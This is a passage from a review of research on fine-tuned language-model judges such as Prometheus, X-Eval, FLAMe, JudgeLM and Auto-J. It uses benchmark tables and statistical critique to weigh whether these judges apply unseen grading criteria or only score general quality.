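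This may be part of the reason, but two other things also changed. The responses are ordinary chat model outputs instead of texts written to deserve a particular score, and they may be harder to tell apart. The labels are GPT-4's grades instead of its intended scores. The base model, which had no training as a judge, also did worse on these benchmarks, so overfitting can't be the only cause of the fall.

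The 13-billion-parameter version of Prometheus still improves on its base model's correlation by 0.255 on Vicuna Bench, 0.493 on MT Bench and 0.202 on FLASK Eval. The MT Bench gain is so large partly because the base model did unusually badly there, with a correlation just below zero. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the three gains are 0.282, 0.161 and 0.096. The gains average 0.317 for the larger model and 0.180 for the smaller one, less than the 0.410 and 0.384 on the unseen rubrics of Feedback Bench. Some of this improvement may come from learning the output format.

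### Tests against human judgment

The labels so far have all come from GPT-4, but Kim and colleagues also compared Prometheus with human raters on 45 items, each with its own rubric. The correlation was 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With only 45 items, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus is about 0.82 to 0.94, so it was much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but can't be distinguished from GPT-4. Kim and colleagues did not report the base model's correlation with these raters, so the gain from fine-tuning is unknown.

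The 45 items also seem to have been easier than average for Prometheus. On these items, Prometheus and GPT-4 had correlations of 0.897 and 0.882 with the same human scores, so their correlation with each other must have been at least 0.58. On the full Vicuna and MT benchmarks, it was only about 0.47. The sample included items from both benchmarks and from Feedback Bench, where Prometheus does best. It left out mathematics and coding questions, where Kim and colleagues say GPT-4 is hard to beat.

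They also tested Prometheus on human choices between two responses, although it had been trained only to score single responses. It scored each response separately, without a reference answer, repeating this until one scored higher. On 221 pairs testing helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities, it agreed with people 79.2% of the time, against 73.8% for its base model, a difference of 12 pairs. The 12-rubric model agreed 67.4% of the time, less than the base model. This is better evidence for the value of broad training than the Feedback Bench comparison, because people supplied the labels and the data came from a source new to both models, though helpfulness and honesty are hardly new criteria.

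Liu and colleagues ran a more thorough test with human labels. Their judge, X-Eval, is fine-tuned from Flan-T5-large, a Google model with only 780 million parameters. In the first of two training stages, they turned human ratings into four kinds of task: giving a score, choosing the better of two texts, ranking three texts and answering a yes-or-no question. Every prompt defined the aspect being judged.

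The second stage used the same tasks but added the human verdicts on other aspects of the same text, written as sentences such as "The response is unnatural." The judge could then learn which aspects tend to go together. When X-Eval grades an unseen aspect, it has no human verdicts, so it uses its own verdict on the most similar aspect.

Liu and colleagues tested the judge on FED, a set of human ratings of conversations, and on descriptions of hotels and restaurants. The table shows average Spearman correlations between the judge's scores and human ratings on aspects the judge was not trained on.

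| Judge | Whole conversations | Single replies | Hotel and restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large, untuned | 0.395 | 0.247 | 0.225 |
| Trained without definitions | 0.399 | 0.300 | 0.283 |
| First stage only | 0.445 | 0.342 | 0.295 |
| X-Eval, both stages | 0.485 | 0.398 | 0.303 |
| UniEval | 0.030 | 0.215 | 0.282 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 0.573 | 0.455 | 0.269 |

X-Eval achieved higher correlations than its base model in all three settings, by 0.090, 0.151 and 0.078. In FED, it improved on 10 of the 11 aspects, but its correlation on flexibility, a chatbot's ability to adapt to the user, fell from 0.424 to 0.324. The gains don't seem to be explained by test criteria that nearly duplicate training ones. Interestingness, which is almost the same as the training aspect engagingness, improved by 0.171, less than specificity (0.195) and correctness (0.196).

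On whole conversations, the judge trained on yes-or-no questions without definitions barely improved on the base model, whereas the first-stage judge, which had definitions and a wider mix of tasks, gained 0.050. This fits the view that judges should learn to read criteria, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the definitions from that of the extra tasks. UniEval, an earlier and narrower judge that also answers yes-or-no questions without definitions, did better than X-Eval on the interestingness of single replies but had almost no correlation with human ratings of whole conversations. Liu and colleagues think it had probably overfitted to single replies.

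X-Eval is designed to grade related aspects first, but the choice of aspect made little difference on single replies. Its correlation was 0.398 when it used the most similar aspect and 0.381 when it used a random one.

The average gain on unseen aspects was about a third of the gain on seen ones, where training raised the average correlation from 0.214 to 0.605 on dialogue replies and from 0.240 to 0.480 on summaries. The comparison is rough because the seen and unseen aspects come from different datasets, but a third is far below the 98% that Prometheus carried over within one source.

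### More than a hundred tasks

Vu and colleagues trained FLAMe on the widest range of tasks, 102 in all. They wrote a definition and instructions for each task, following the original instructions to the human raters where these existed. They hypothesised that a large, varied collection would teach a judge general patterns of human judgment and reduce the influence of any one noisy dataset.

At least one of three versions of FLAMe outperformed the leading proprietary judges of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 8 of 12 benchmarks, 7 of them held out. The main version alone did so on six. Beating GPT-4o is weak evidence that judge training generalises, because the two models differ in many other ways. Comparing FLAMe with its base model, PaLM-2-24B, is more informative. The base model had already gone through general instruction tuning, so any improvement comes from the training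 as a judge. The table gives the scores of PaLM-2-24B and the main version of FLAMe in per cent.

| Benchmark | What the judge assesses | Base model | FLAMe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummFeedback | Single summaries | 13.3 | 48.0 | +34.7 |
| HelpSteer (not held out) | Five qualities of a response | 20.0 | 48.4 | +28.4 |
| LLM-AggreFact | Whether a document supports a claim | 54.8 | 81.1 | +26.3 |
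| ContrSearch | Continuations of a text | 46.0 | 69.9 | +23.9 |
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 62.9 | 86.0 | +23.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | General preference | 52.3 | 58.2 | +5.9 |
| HHH | Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | 85.5 | 91.4 | +5.9 |
| LitTrans | Literary translations | 62.5 | 67.2 | +4.7 |
| RankGen | Continuations of a text | 58.2 | 62.1 | +3.9 |
| LFQAEval | Long answers to questions | 70.3 | 74.2 | +3.9 |
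| Dipper | Paraphrases | 48.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| CoPoet | Poems | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |

FLAMe improved on 9 of the 11 held-out benchmarks. The average gain was 12.0 points, but the median was only 5.9. Vu and colleagues tested at most 256 examples per task on every benchmark except RewardBench. For a benchmark with one task, this gives a margin of error of about 6 points on each score. Most of the small gains could therefore be due to chance when considered individually, though together they suggest a modest real improvement.

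Most of the large gains are on benchmarks similar to datasets in the training data, including SummFeedback and LLM-AggreFact. On RewardBench, the judge's reasoning score rose from 45.2% to 94.7%. That category consists of mathematics and programming problems, and the training data included pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems in both subjects. The score on the harder chat questions rose by only 5.0 points.

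Even the reasoning result may not reflect better judgment. Vu and colleagues point out that the correct answer is the longer one in only 6.5% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would score very well on them. Training may have taught FLAMe to check solutions, to stop favouring long ones, or both.

ContrSearch is the main exception, because no training dataset is an obvious match for it, but FLAMe's score on it is unstable. The main version of FLAMe scored 69.9%, while one trained for just 50 more steps scored 57.5%. A third, which Vu and colleagues trained on a mixture chosen to suit RewardBench, scored 48.7%.

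In early experiments, Vu and colleagues found only weak correlations between FLAMe's performance on RewardBench and on their other held-out tasks. If training on many tasks produced one general ability to judge, versions of FLAMe that did better on one benchmark should usually do better on others. Some of what FLAMe learns therefore seems specific to particular kinds of grading.

### How far the three judges had to generalise

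The main Prometheus result is for new criteria from a familiar source. On Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, Prometheus was also tested on new questions and new kinds of responses, although the same researchers wrote the rubrics and GPT-4 again provided the labels. X-Eval and FLAMe were also tested on new datasets and types of text, though FLAMe's criteria were often familiar.

All three judges beat their base models in most of these settings, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning only improves judging on the training criteria. But the gain is smaller on tests that differ more from the training data.

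All three base models are now old, and later work starts from better ones. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) again relies on scale and variety, with 2.5 million training samples from five kinds of evaluation task. Paramasivam and Rajkumar's RubriX judge was right 75.4% of the time on held-out rubrics from its training sources, compared with 49.8% for a prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open model released in 2025.

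Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles, trained a judge based on Qwen3-8B on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The judge ordered pairs of responses correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the base model and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. This is a same-source test, since one team wrote all the principles and produced the training and test labels in similar ways, although people also checked the test labels. The result shows that judge training can still improve a much better base model, but this training used reinforcement learning. Prometheus, X-Eval and FLAMe used supervised fine-tuning. When Yu and colleagues tried that method on the same data, accuracy on the unseen principles fell to 62.3%, nine points below the base model.

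## The case that fine-tuning leaves a judge fit only for its training task

Huang and colleagues would predict the nine-point fall that Yu and colleagues saw after supervised fine-tuning. They call a fine-tuned judge a "task-specific classifier", meaning that it has lost its general ability to follow instructions and can only judge text like its training data. They first posted the study in 2024 and published a revised version in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

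### The four judges

They tested four judges from 2023, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

| Judge | Base model | Source of training labels | Task in training | Criterion in the training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | GPT-4 | Scoring two responses side by side | Always helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail |
| PandaLM | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | Picking the better of two responses | None |
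| Auto-J | Llama-2-Chat | GPT-4, checked against human choices for pairs | Picking the better of two responses, or scoring one | None |
| Prometheus | Llama-2-Chat | GPT-4 | Scoring one response | 1,000 different rubrics |

Neither JudgeLM nor Auto-J was trained on prompts whose criteria varied. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained their judge on 100,000 pairs of answers, always with the same four qualities in the prompt. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) wrote 332 criteria for 58 kinds of request and showed them to GPT-4 when it produced the training verdicts for Auto-J. They first put the criteria in Auto-J's own prompts too, but the resulting models did badly and often just paraphrased the criteria. They then removed the criteria from the prompts, so that Auto-J had to learn them from the verdicts.

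The criterion never varied in the training of JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J, so if these judges ignore a new one, that fits Kim and colleagues' view and Huang and colleagues' view equally well. The two views lead to different predictions only for Prometheus.

### Changing the format

Huang and colleagues ran each judge on the others' test sets, changing its prompt as little as possible. The first three columns below give the percentage of pairs on which the judge's verdict matched the label. The last column gives the Pearson correlation on the unseen rubrics of Feedback Bench, where the judge scores responses one at a time.

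| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Feedback Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus-13B, both answers in one prompt | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus-13B, one answer at a time | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.563 |
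| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.743 |

The most striking result is that Prometheus was right 24.6% of the time on JudgeLM's test. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there are three possible verdicts (first answer better, second better, or a tie). The prompt required two scores, which Prometheus had never been trained to give. Huang and colleagues don't report what it wrote instead.

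When Prometheus graded each answer separately and the higher score decided the winner, it reached 54.2%. That is still poor, partly because a five-point scale produces many ties. But on Auto-J's test, the same change raised Prometheus from 16.2% to 47.8%, ahead of GPT-3.5 and of JudgeLM and PandaLM, which had trained on pairs. So most of the collapse on that test came from the unfamiliar output format, not from an inability to tell better answers from worse ones.

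Judges transferred much better within a format. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, 72.2% to 69.0%, and JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM on the same test. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 49% of the questions in that test are of kinds missing from JudgeLM's own test set, which covers the same categories as its training data. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a judge works only on its own data, but all three judges were applying some notion of overall quality, so the criterion was hardly new.

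JudgeLM and PandaLM did badly at scoring single responses. Their correlations of about 0.38 are lower than the roughly 0.45 that Kim and colleagues measured for untuned Llama-2-Chat, though that model had a reference answer. Auto-J, which had trained in both formats but had never seen a rubric in training, reached 0.591. The version of Prometheus trained without rubrics reached 0.745 on the same items, so Auto-J's score doesn't prove that it could read a rubric.

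Huang and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers with two standard prompting techniques, asking for an explanation before the verdict and including a few worked examples. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not explain first when asked, and kept to the output format they had learned. This is the study's clearest case of a judge not following an instruction. Worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but this is weak evidence of damage from fine-tuning because they also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%.

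All four judges were trained on single exchanges. On multi-turn conversations, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

### Changing the criterion

The tests most relevant to unseen criteria cover factuality, toxicity and safety. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether an answer, summary or dialogue reply contains invented facts. In ToxicChat, it decides whether a message is toxic, and in SALAD-Bench, it decides which of two responses is safer. Huang and colleagues gave Auto-J and Prometheus each test twice, once with a prompt that named the quality being judged and once with the judge's original prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

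| Test | Auto-J, quality named | Auto-J, original prompt | Prometheus, quality named | Prometheus, original prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, answers | 58.3 | 59.6 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 72.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.1 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 72.0 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 63.1 | 64.5 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat | 87.4 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 94.5 |
| SALAD-Bench | 86.9 | 71.8 | – | – | 98.8 |

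In the first four rows, naming the quality in the prompt never helped. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges have lost the general ability to understand instructions, so that the prompt "is not taking effect".

The SALAD-Bench row contradicts this, because there the new prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points. That prompt named safety and described what counts as unsafe, but it also removed the option of calling a tie, so the reason for the gain is unclear. If every pair in the test has a safer response, each tie counts as an error, and forcing a choice would raise accuracy even if the safety wording had no effect. Even then, Auto-J must have followed the instruction to choose, so the prompt took effect on either explanation. Safety may also not have been a new criterion for Auto-J, since Li and colleagues drew some of its training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences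 collected for safety work.

The rows where accuracy didn't change are also weaker evidence than they seem. A prompt could change a fifth of a judge's verdicts, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, and its accuracy would stay the same. Huang and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed.

Huang and colleagues' scoring method could also hide an effect. HaluEval and ToxicChat have yes-or-no labels, but these judges give scores, so the researchers searched for the cut-off score that best separated the two classes. If naming factuality made a judge mark every answer two points lower, the best cut-off would also fall by two points and accuracy would stay the same.

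Some of the tests may also have been too hard for the judges under any prompt, including one that told them to look for false answers. Spotting an invented fact requires having the true one, and a model with 7 billion parameters stores relatively few facts. Even GPT-3.5 scored only 57.5% on the HaluEval answers, slightly less than Auto-J.

ToxicChat has the opposite problem. The error rates that Zhu and colleagues report for it imply that about one message in eight is toxic. A judge that never found anything toxic would then be right about 87% of the time, which is almost exactly Auto-J's score. (The two studies may have used different versions of the test.)

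Prometheus, the only one of the four trained to read rubrics, was at a further disadvantage. Kim and colleagues always trained it with a reference answer in the prompt, but the prompt that Huang and colleagues print for it has none. Removing the reference answer had already lowered the correlation of the 7-billion-parameter version, the one used here, by about a quarter on Feedback Bench. Huang and colleagues also don't print the rubrics they wrote for these tests or say what took the rubric's place in the original prompt, so it is hard to know how much the two prompts differed.

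Even with these allowances, the Prometheus results count against Kim and colleagues. Prometheus was supposed to have learned to use the rubric in its prompt, but it did slightly worse on all four tests when the rubric matched the task. A judge that uses rubrics well should have improved at least on toxicity, which takes little factual knowledge.

### A much smaller model trained on the same data

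To support their use of the word "classifier", Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each of the four training sets. The first was Vicuna, trained to write out its verdict like an ordinary judge. The second was Vicuna with the part that produces words replaced by a layer that outputs only a label or a number. The third was DeBERTa, an older kind of model that reads text but doesn't generate it, and is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

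| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released judge, on its own test | 82.4 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, label only | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa, label only | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 | 0.813 |

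DeBERTa nearly matched the judges on every test except Auto-J's, where many items were probably too long for it. Huang and colleagues infer that the large models' ability to generate text adds almost nothing, because all the models are fitting the same data.

They also compared the models' outputs with one another. On Feedback Bench, the scores of the three new models had correlations of 0.954 to 0.977 with each other, but only 0.623 to 0.630 with GPT-4's scores. Some agreement is inevitable between models that learned from the same labels. A rough check shows how much. If two judges make unrelated errors, the correlation between their scores should be about

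r₁₂ ≈ r₁ × r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the labels. For the two Vicuna models on seen rubrics, this gives 0.826 × 0.846 = 0.70, far below the observed 0.961. For GPT-4 and the Vicuna model that writes its verdict, it gives 0.742 × 0.826 = 0.61, close to the observed 0.630.

So the trained models make many of the same mistakes as each other, while GPT-4 makes different ones. (The GPT-4 figure is approximate, since Kim and colleagues also reported 0.742 for an older version and the number may have been copied from them.) This pattern supports Huang and colleagues more strongly than the raw correlations they cite. It suggests that the models learned habits from the Feedback Collection that have little to do with how GPT-4 applies a rubric.

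None of this shows that the judges cannot apply a new criterion. DeBERTa's correlation was 0.813 on the unseen rubrics, only 0.022 lower than on the seen ones. Either a small classifier can learn to apply unseen rubrics, or the unseen rubrics of Feedback Bench are so easy that a model can do well without understanding them. The second seems more likely, given how well Prometheus did there without rubrics, and it would undermine Kim and colleagues' best result. But the first is still possible, since RubriX, which also generates no text, beat a prompted model on held-out criteria.

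Judges that score about equally on familiar data can also differ widely on unfamiliar data, as another experiment in the same study shows. For the published version, Huang and colleagues retrained several variants of JudgeLM, including one that gave only scores and one that wrote an explanation first. On JudgeLM's own test, the score-only model reached 82.7% and the explaining model 82.3%. On SALAD-Bench, whose criterion was not among the four in JudgeLM's training prompt, the score-only model reached 85.6% and the explaining model 75.2%. DeBERTa and the large judges could differ just as much on a new criterion, but Huang and colleagues did not run DeBERTa on the factuality, toxicity and safety tests.

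### Whether fine-tuning did the damage

Huang and colleagues say the judges "lost" abilities, which implies that the base models had them. They compare the judges with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and, in the published version, two other general models, but never with the untuned base models. A judge with 7 billion parameters may trail GPT-4 simply because it is much smaller and weaker.

The judges' developers did test base models, which performed badly. Zhu and colleagues found that untuned Vicuna-13B failed to give a pair of scores on 77% of their questions, while JudgeLM always gave one. On Auto-J's test, Li and colleagues measured 29.8% agreement with human choices for Llama-2-Chat 13B and 55.0% for Auto-J, which they had trained from it. The untuned 70-billion-parameter version reached 46.1%. These are the developers' own tests and don't involve new criteria, but they show that the base models were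 already poor graders, so fine-tuning didn't spoil competent ones.

The same doubt applies to another of Huang and colleagues' findings, that fine-tuned judges favour polished answers. They tested the judges on LLMBar, which includes four sets of answer pairs in which the worse answer is more fluent or longer but doesn't do what the user asked. The fine-tuned judges picked the right answer in 16.5% to 46.8% of cases, compared with 64.2% to 76.6% for GPT-4. DeBERTa did better than the fine-tuned language models on all four sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from training models to generate fluent text. If that's right, the models had the bias before anyone fine-tuned them as judges.

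Zhu and colleagues had already noticed that judges overfit to a prompt format, and they found a partial remedy. A version of JudgeLM trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs. Agreement fell to 73.1% when they added reference answers to the test prompts, even though references should make the task easier. A version trained on a random mixture of prompts with and without references scored 76.9% without them and 80.4% with them. The mixed training fixed only a variation that they had anticipated, but it suggests that the rigidity comes from training on one fixed template. Later training methods extend this approach.

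They also report a toxicity result that is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues'. A larger JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, classified 89.7% of ToxicChat messages correctly, compared with 88.1% for GPT-4 using the same prompt. On F1, which balances missed toxic messages against false alarms, JudgeLM scored 60.3 and GPT-4 scored 60.9. JudgeLM's training prompt never mentioned toxicity. The larger model may have been more capable before fine-tuning, and without a score for untuned Vicuna-33B, we can't tell how much the fine-tuning contributed.

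Huang and colleagues accept that more training data might ease some of the problems, but argue that there will always be new domains and tasks it doesn't cover. *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also describes existing judges as inflexible and limited in their uses, but introduces one whose criteria can be set separately for each item.

### Sending the doubtful cases to GPT-4

In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called CascadedEval. A fine-tuned judge grades everything, and GPT-4 regrades the half of the items about which the judge was least confident. They measure confidence from the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible next token as it writes its evaluation:

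SE = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(yₜᵛ) log p(yₜᵛ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the evaluation, and p(yₜᵛ) is the probability of vocabulary item v at position t. The formula gives the average entropy of the judge's choices, which is lower when the judge is more confident. If the judge gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy at that position is 0.33, and if it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69.

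A judge may also be confident merely because the next word is easy to guess. To remove this effect, Huang and colleagues run the base model on the same text and subtract its entropy:

SE-Cali = SE(judge) − SE(base model)

The difference is meant to isolate the confidence that fine-tuning added, and so identify items that resemble the training data. The table shows average accuracy over SALAD-Bench and the three pairwise tests. Huang and colleagues didn't compare against random routing, whose expected accuracy is midway between the judge's and GPT-4's.

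| Judge | Alone | Random half to GPT-4 (expected) | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 77.2 | 78.9 |

CascadedEval comes within two points of GPT-4 for half the API fees. Sending a random half of the items to GPT-4 would have produced more than half of the improvement, and the confidence measure adds about three points. CascadedEval would not help a user who wanted a local judge for confidential data, because half of the data would still go to an outside company. Huang and colleagues left CascadedEval out of the published version, where they write that they have not presented a solution.

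Subtracting the base model's entropy made little difference. Averaged over the same tests, JudgeLM's accuracy on its more confident half was 79.6% when that half was selected by plain entropy and 79.1% when it was selected by the corrected measure. For Auto-J, the figures were 73.6% and 74.0%.

JudgeLM's training prompt never asked about safety. On the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, it still judged 95.1% of items correctly in the half where it was more confident, as measured by the plain entropy of its own probabilities, compared with 82.5% in a random half. Its accuracy on the confident half was close to GPT-4's overall accuracy.

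## Whether the judge reads the criterion or scores general quality

JudgeLM may have done well on safety without generalising to it. The safer of two responses is often the better one overall, so a judge that always picks the better response will usually pick the safer one. The same doubt applies to most tests of unseen criteria, because a clear response also tends to be accurate, relevant and polite. If good responses score well under nearly every criterion, a judge can pass these tests by scoring general quality and ignoring the criterion it was given.

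### How conflicting criteria expose the difference

Suppose a judge has to choose between two messages to a manager. Message A is "report's gonna be a day late, soz", and message B is "I am sorry to let you know that the sales report will reach you a day late."

| Criterion | Right choice | Choice of a judge that ignores the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | B | B |
| Courtesy | B | B |
| Brevity | A | B |

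Message B is better for most purposes, so a judge that scores general quality picks it every time and is right on two of the three criteria. Message B is also better on grammar, spelling and completeness, so adding those criteria raises the judge's accuracy to five out of six, or 83%, even though it still hasn't used any of the criteria.

A stricter score uses only pairs of criteria that favour different messages, such as formality and brevity, and counts a pair as correct only if the judge gets both verdicts right. A judge that ignores the criterion picks the same message both times, so it scores 0%. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would score 25% on average.

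### A judge trained without rubrics

Kim and colleagues measured how much Prometheus depends on its rubrics by retraining the 7-billion-parameter version with one part of the training examples missing. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Model | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama-2-Chat 7B) | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.175 |
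| Prometheus 7B | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Trained without rubrics | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Trained without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Trained without reference answers | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.925 |

On the unseen rubrics, the judge trained without rubrics scored about the same as GPT-4 and achieved 73% of Prometheus's gain over the base model. DeBERTa scored 0.813 on the same test. Given these two results, a high score on this test is weak evidence that a judge can apply a new rubric.

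The way Kim and colleagues made the data explains much of this. Responses written to deserve a score of 1 are likely to be poor by most standards. GPT-4 also wrote the requests around the rubrics, so a judge can often guess the rubric from the request. The reference answer probably helps most, since a judge can give higher scores to responses that resemble it.

Without the rubric, Prometheus's correlation fell by 0.023 on the seen rubrics of Feedback Bench, and by 0.102 on both its unseen rubrics and Vicuna Bench. Kim and colleagues conclude that losing the rubric does little harm on Feedback Bench but a lot on Vicuna Bench, but the first part holds only for the seen rubrics. The Vicuna Bench result could be due to chance, since it rests on 80 items, but the fall on the unseen rubrics is too large for that. So Prometheus seems to make some use of a new rubric, though less than its headline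 score suggests.

Kim and colleagues call the experiment a training ablation, and they don't say in their appendix on training and inference whether the judge trained without rubrics was also tested without them. If it was, which seems more likely, 0.745 is what a judge can achieve without a criterion. If they left the rubric in the test prompt, the judge may have made some use of it, or the unfamiliar text may have made its judgements worse.

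### Requests where each criterion favours a different response

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that a judge can pass only by using the criterion. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good responses and two criteria, each favouring a different response. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, a criterion about nutritional and historical facts favours one response, and a criterion about economic impact favours the other. Every pair of responses appears under both criteria, so a judge that ignores the criteria is right half the time. In a blind check of 100 items, people agreed with 97% of the labels.

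Pitis and colleagues ran judges with and without the criterion on this reversal test and on Preference Bench, a set of 1,998 response pairs related to Feedback Bench. They then repeated Preference Bench with an instruction to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher as the criterion. They kept the labels the same, so a judge that follows the instruction should score close to 0%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

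| Judge | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion | Reversal test, no criterion | Reversal test, with criterion | Preference Bench, asked for bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 95.0 | 95.1 | 50.3 | 79.9 | 71.1 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 89.4 | 91.5 | 51.0 | 86.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B), untuned | 88.3 | 89.8 | 49.4 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4 | 86.0 | 50.2 | 90.1 | 30.9 |

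Prometheus 2 was already right 95% of the time on Preference Bench without the criterion, so adding it made almost no difference. On the reversal test, adding the criterion raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 79.9%. So this fine-tuned judge does use criteria, including criteria from a dataset it was not trained on.

A simple model puts the reversal scores on a more useful scale. Suppose a judge applies the criterion correctly on a share s of the items and ignores it on the rest, where it is right half the time. Its accuracy a is then

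a = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2a − 1

This gives 60% for Prometheus 2, 70% for untuned Llama 3 and 80% for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 is not the base model of Prometheus 2, and Pitis and colleagues didn't test that base model, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning did harm. Prometheus 2 also saw both responses in one prompt, while the other judges scored each response separately.

The result for Mistral RM is harder to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' view. This reward model was trained on overall preferences without stated criteria, yet it applied new criteria slightly more often than untuned Llama 3. Pitis and colleagues presented the criterion as something the response should satisfy, so the model could treat it as part of the user's request. A fine-tuned model may be able to use a criterion more easily in that form than in an unfamiliar judging prompt.

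The criteria were deliberately made easy to apply, to avoid ambiguous labels. A judge can often match a word like "economic" to the essay that discusses economics. The test therefore shows whether the criterion affects the verdict, but provides little evidence of how well a judge would apply a subtler criterion.

When the criterion asked for bad examples, Prometheus 2 still picked the better response 71.1% of the time. Untuned Llama 3 did so 86.5% of the time, so fine-tuned judges are not the only ones that ignore this kind of criterion.

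### The same failures in untuned models

Two 2026 studies show that models without judge training can handle a changed rubric poorly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with clinician-written criteria. For 1,000 conversations, a model rewrote a criterion to mean the opposite, and untuned Qwen2.5-7B then judged whether the same response met each version. The verdict reversed, as it should have, in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

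In nearly all the failures, the judge returned "not met" for both versions of the criterion, which happened in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. Some of these verdicts may be correct. If one criterion requires the response to recommend a doctor's visit and its opposite requires it to advise against one, a response that never mentions doctors meets neither.

The judge also had trouble when the criterion stayed the same. Bagaria and colleagues gave it pairs of responses, one written to meet the criterion and one to violate it. It judged both responses correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and both incorrectly in 17.8%. Its low reversal rates therefore partly reflect poor judging in general. They give a rough baseline for small models but don't show the effect of fine-tuning, because the study includes no fine-tuned judge.

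The study also points to the opposite failure, in which the judge relies on the criterion and neglects the response. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 80% and 88%. Verdicts would be partly predictable in this way even if the judge read the response properly, since some criteria are harder to meet than others.

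Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, a different group from the developers of Prometheus, changed only the numbering of the scale. In their reversed rubrics, 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. They converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s and checked whether it matched the score under the normal rubric. Since models don't always repeat their own scores, they also ran the normal rubric twice and took the difference:

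Δ = A_repeat − A_reversed

A_repeat is the rate of exact agreement between the two normal runs, and A_reversed is the rate between a normal run and the converted scores. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same A_reversed, at 0.808 and 0.819. But A_repeat was 0.977 for Gemma and only 0.862 for GPT-5.4, so renumbering lowered agreement by 0.169 for Gemma and about 0.04 for GPT-5.4.

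The team tested seven models on five benchmarks. Δ was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and above their threshold of 0.02 in 30. All seven are general-purpose models, so this study doesn't test fine-tuned judges either. Prometheus might well do worse, since 5 was the best score in every one of its training examples. But a judge can apply the criterion perfectly and still fail this test if it defaults to giving better responses higher numbers. Renumbering only tests whether a judge uses the score descriptions, which are one part of a rubric.

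### Damage to one quality at a time

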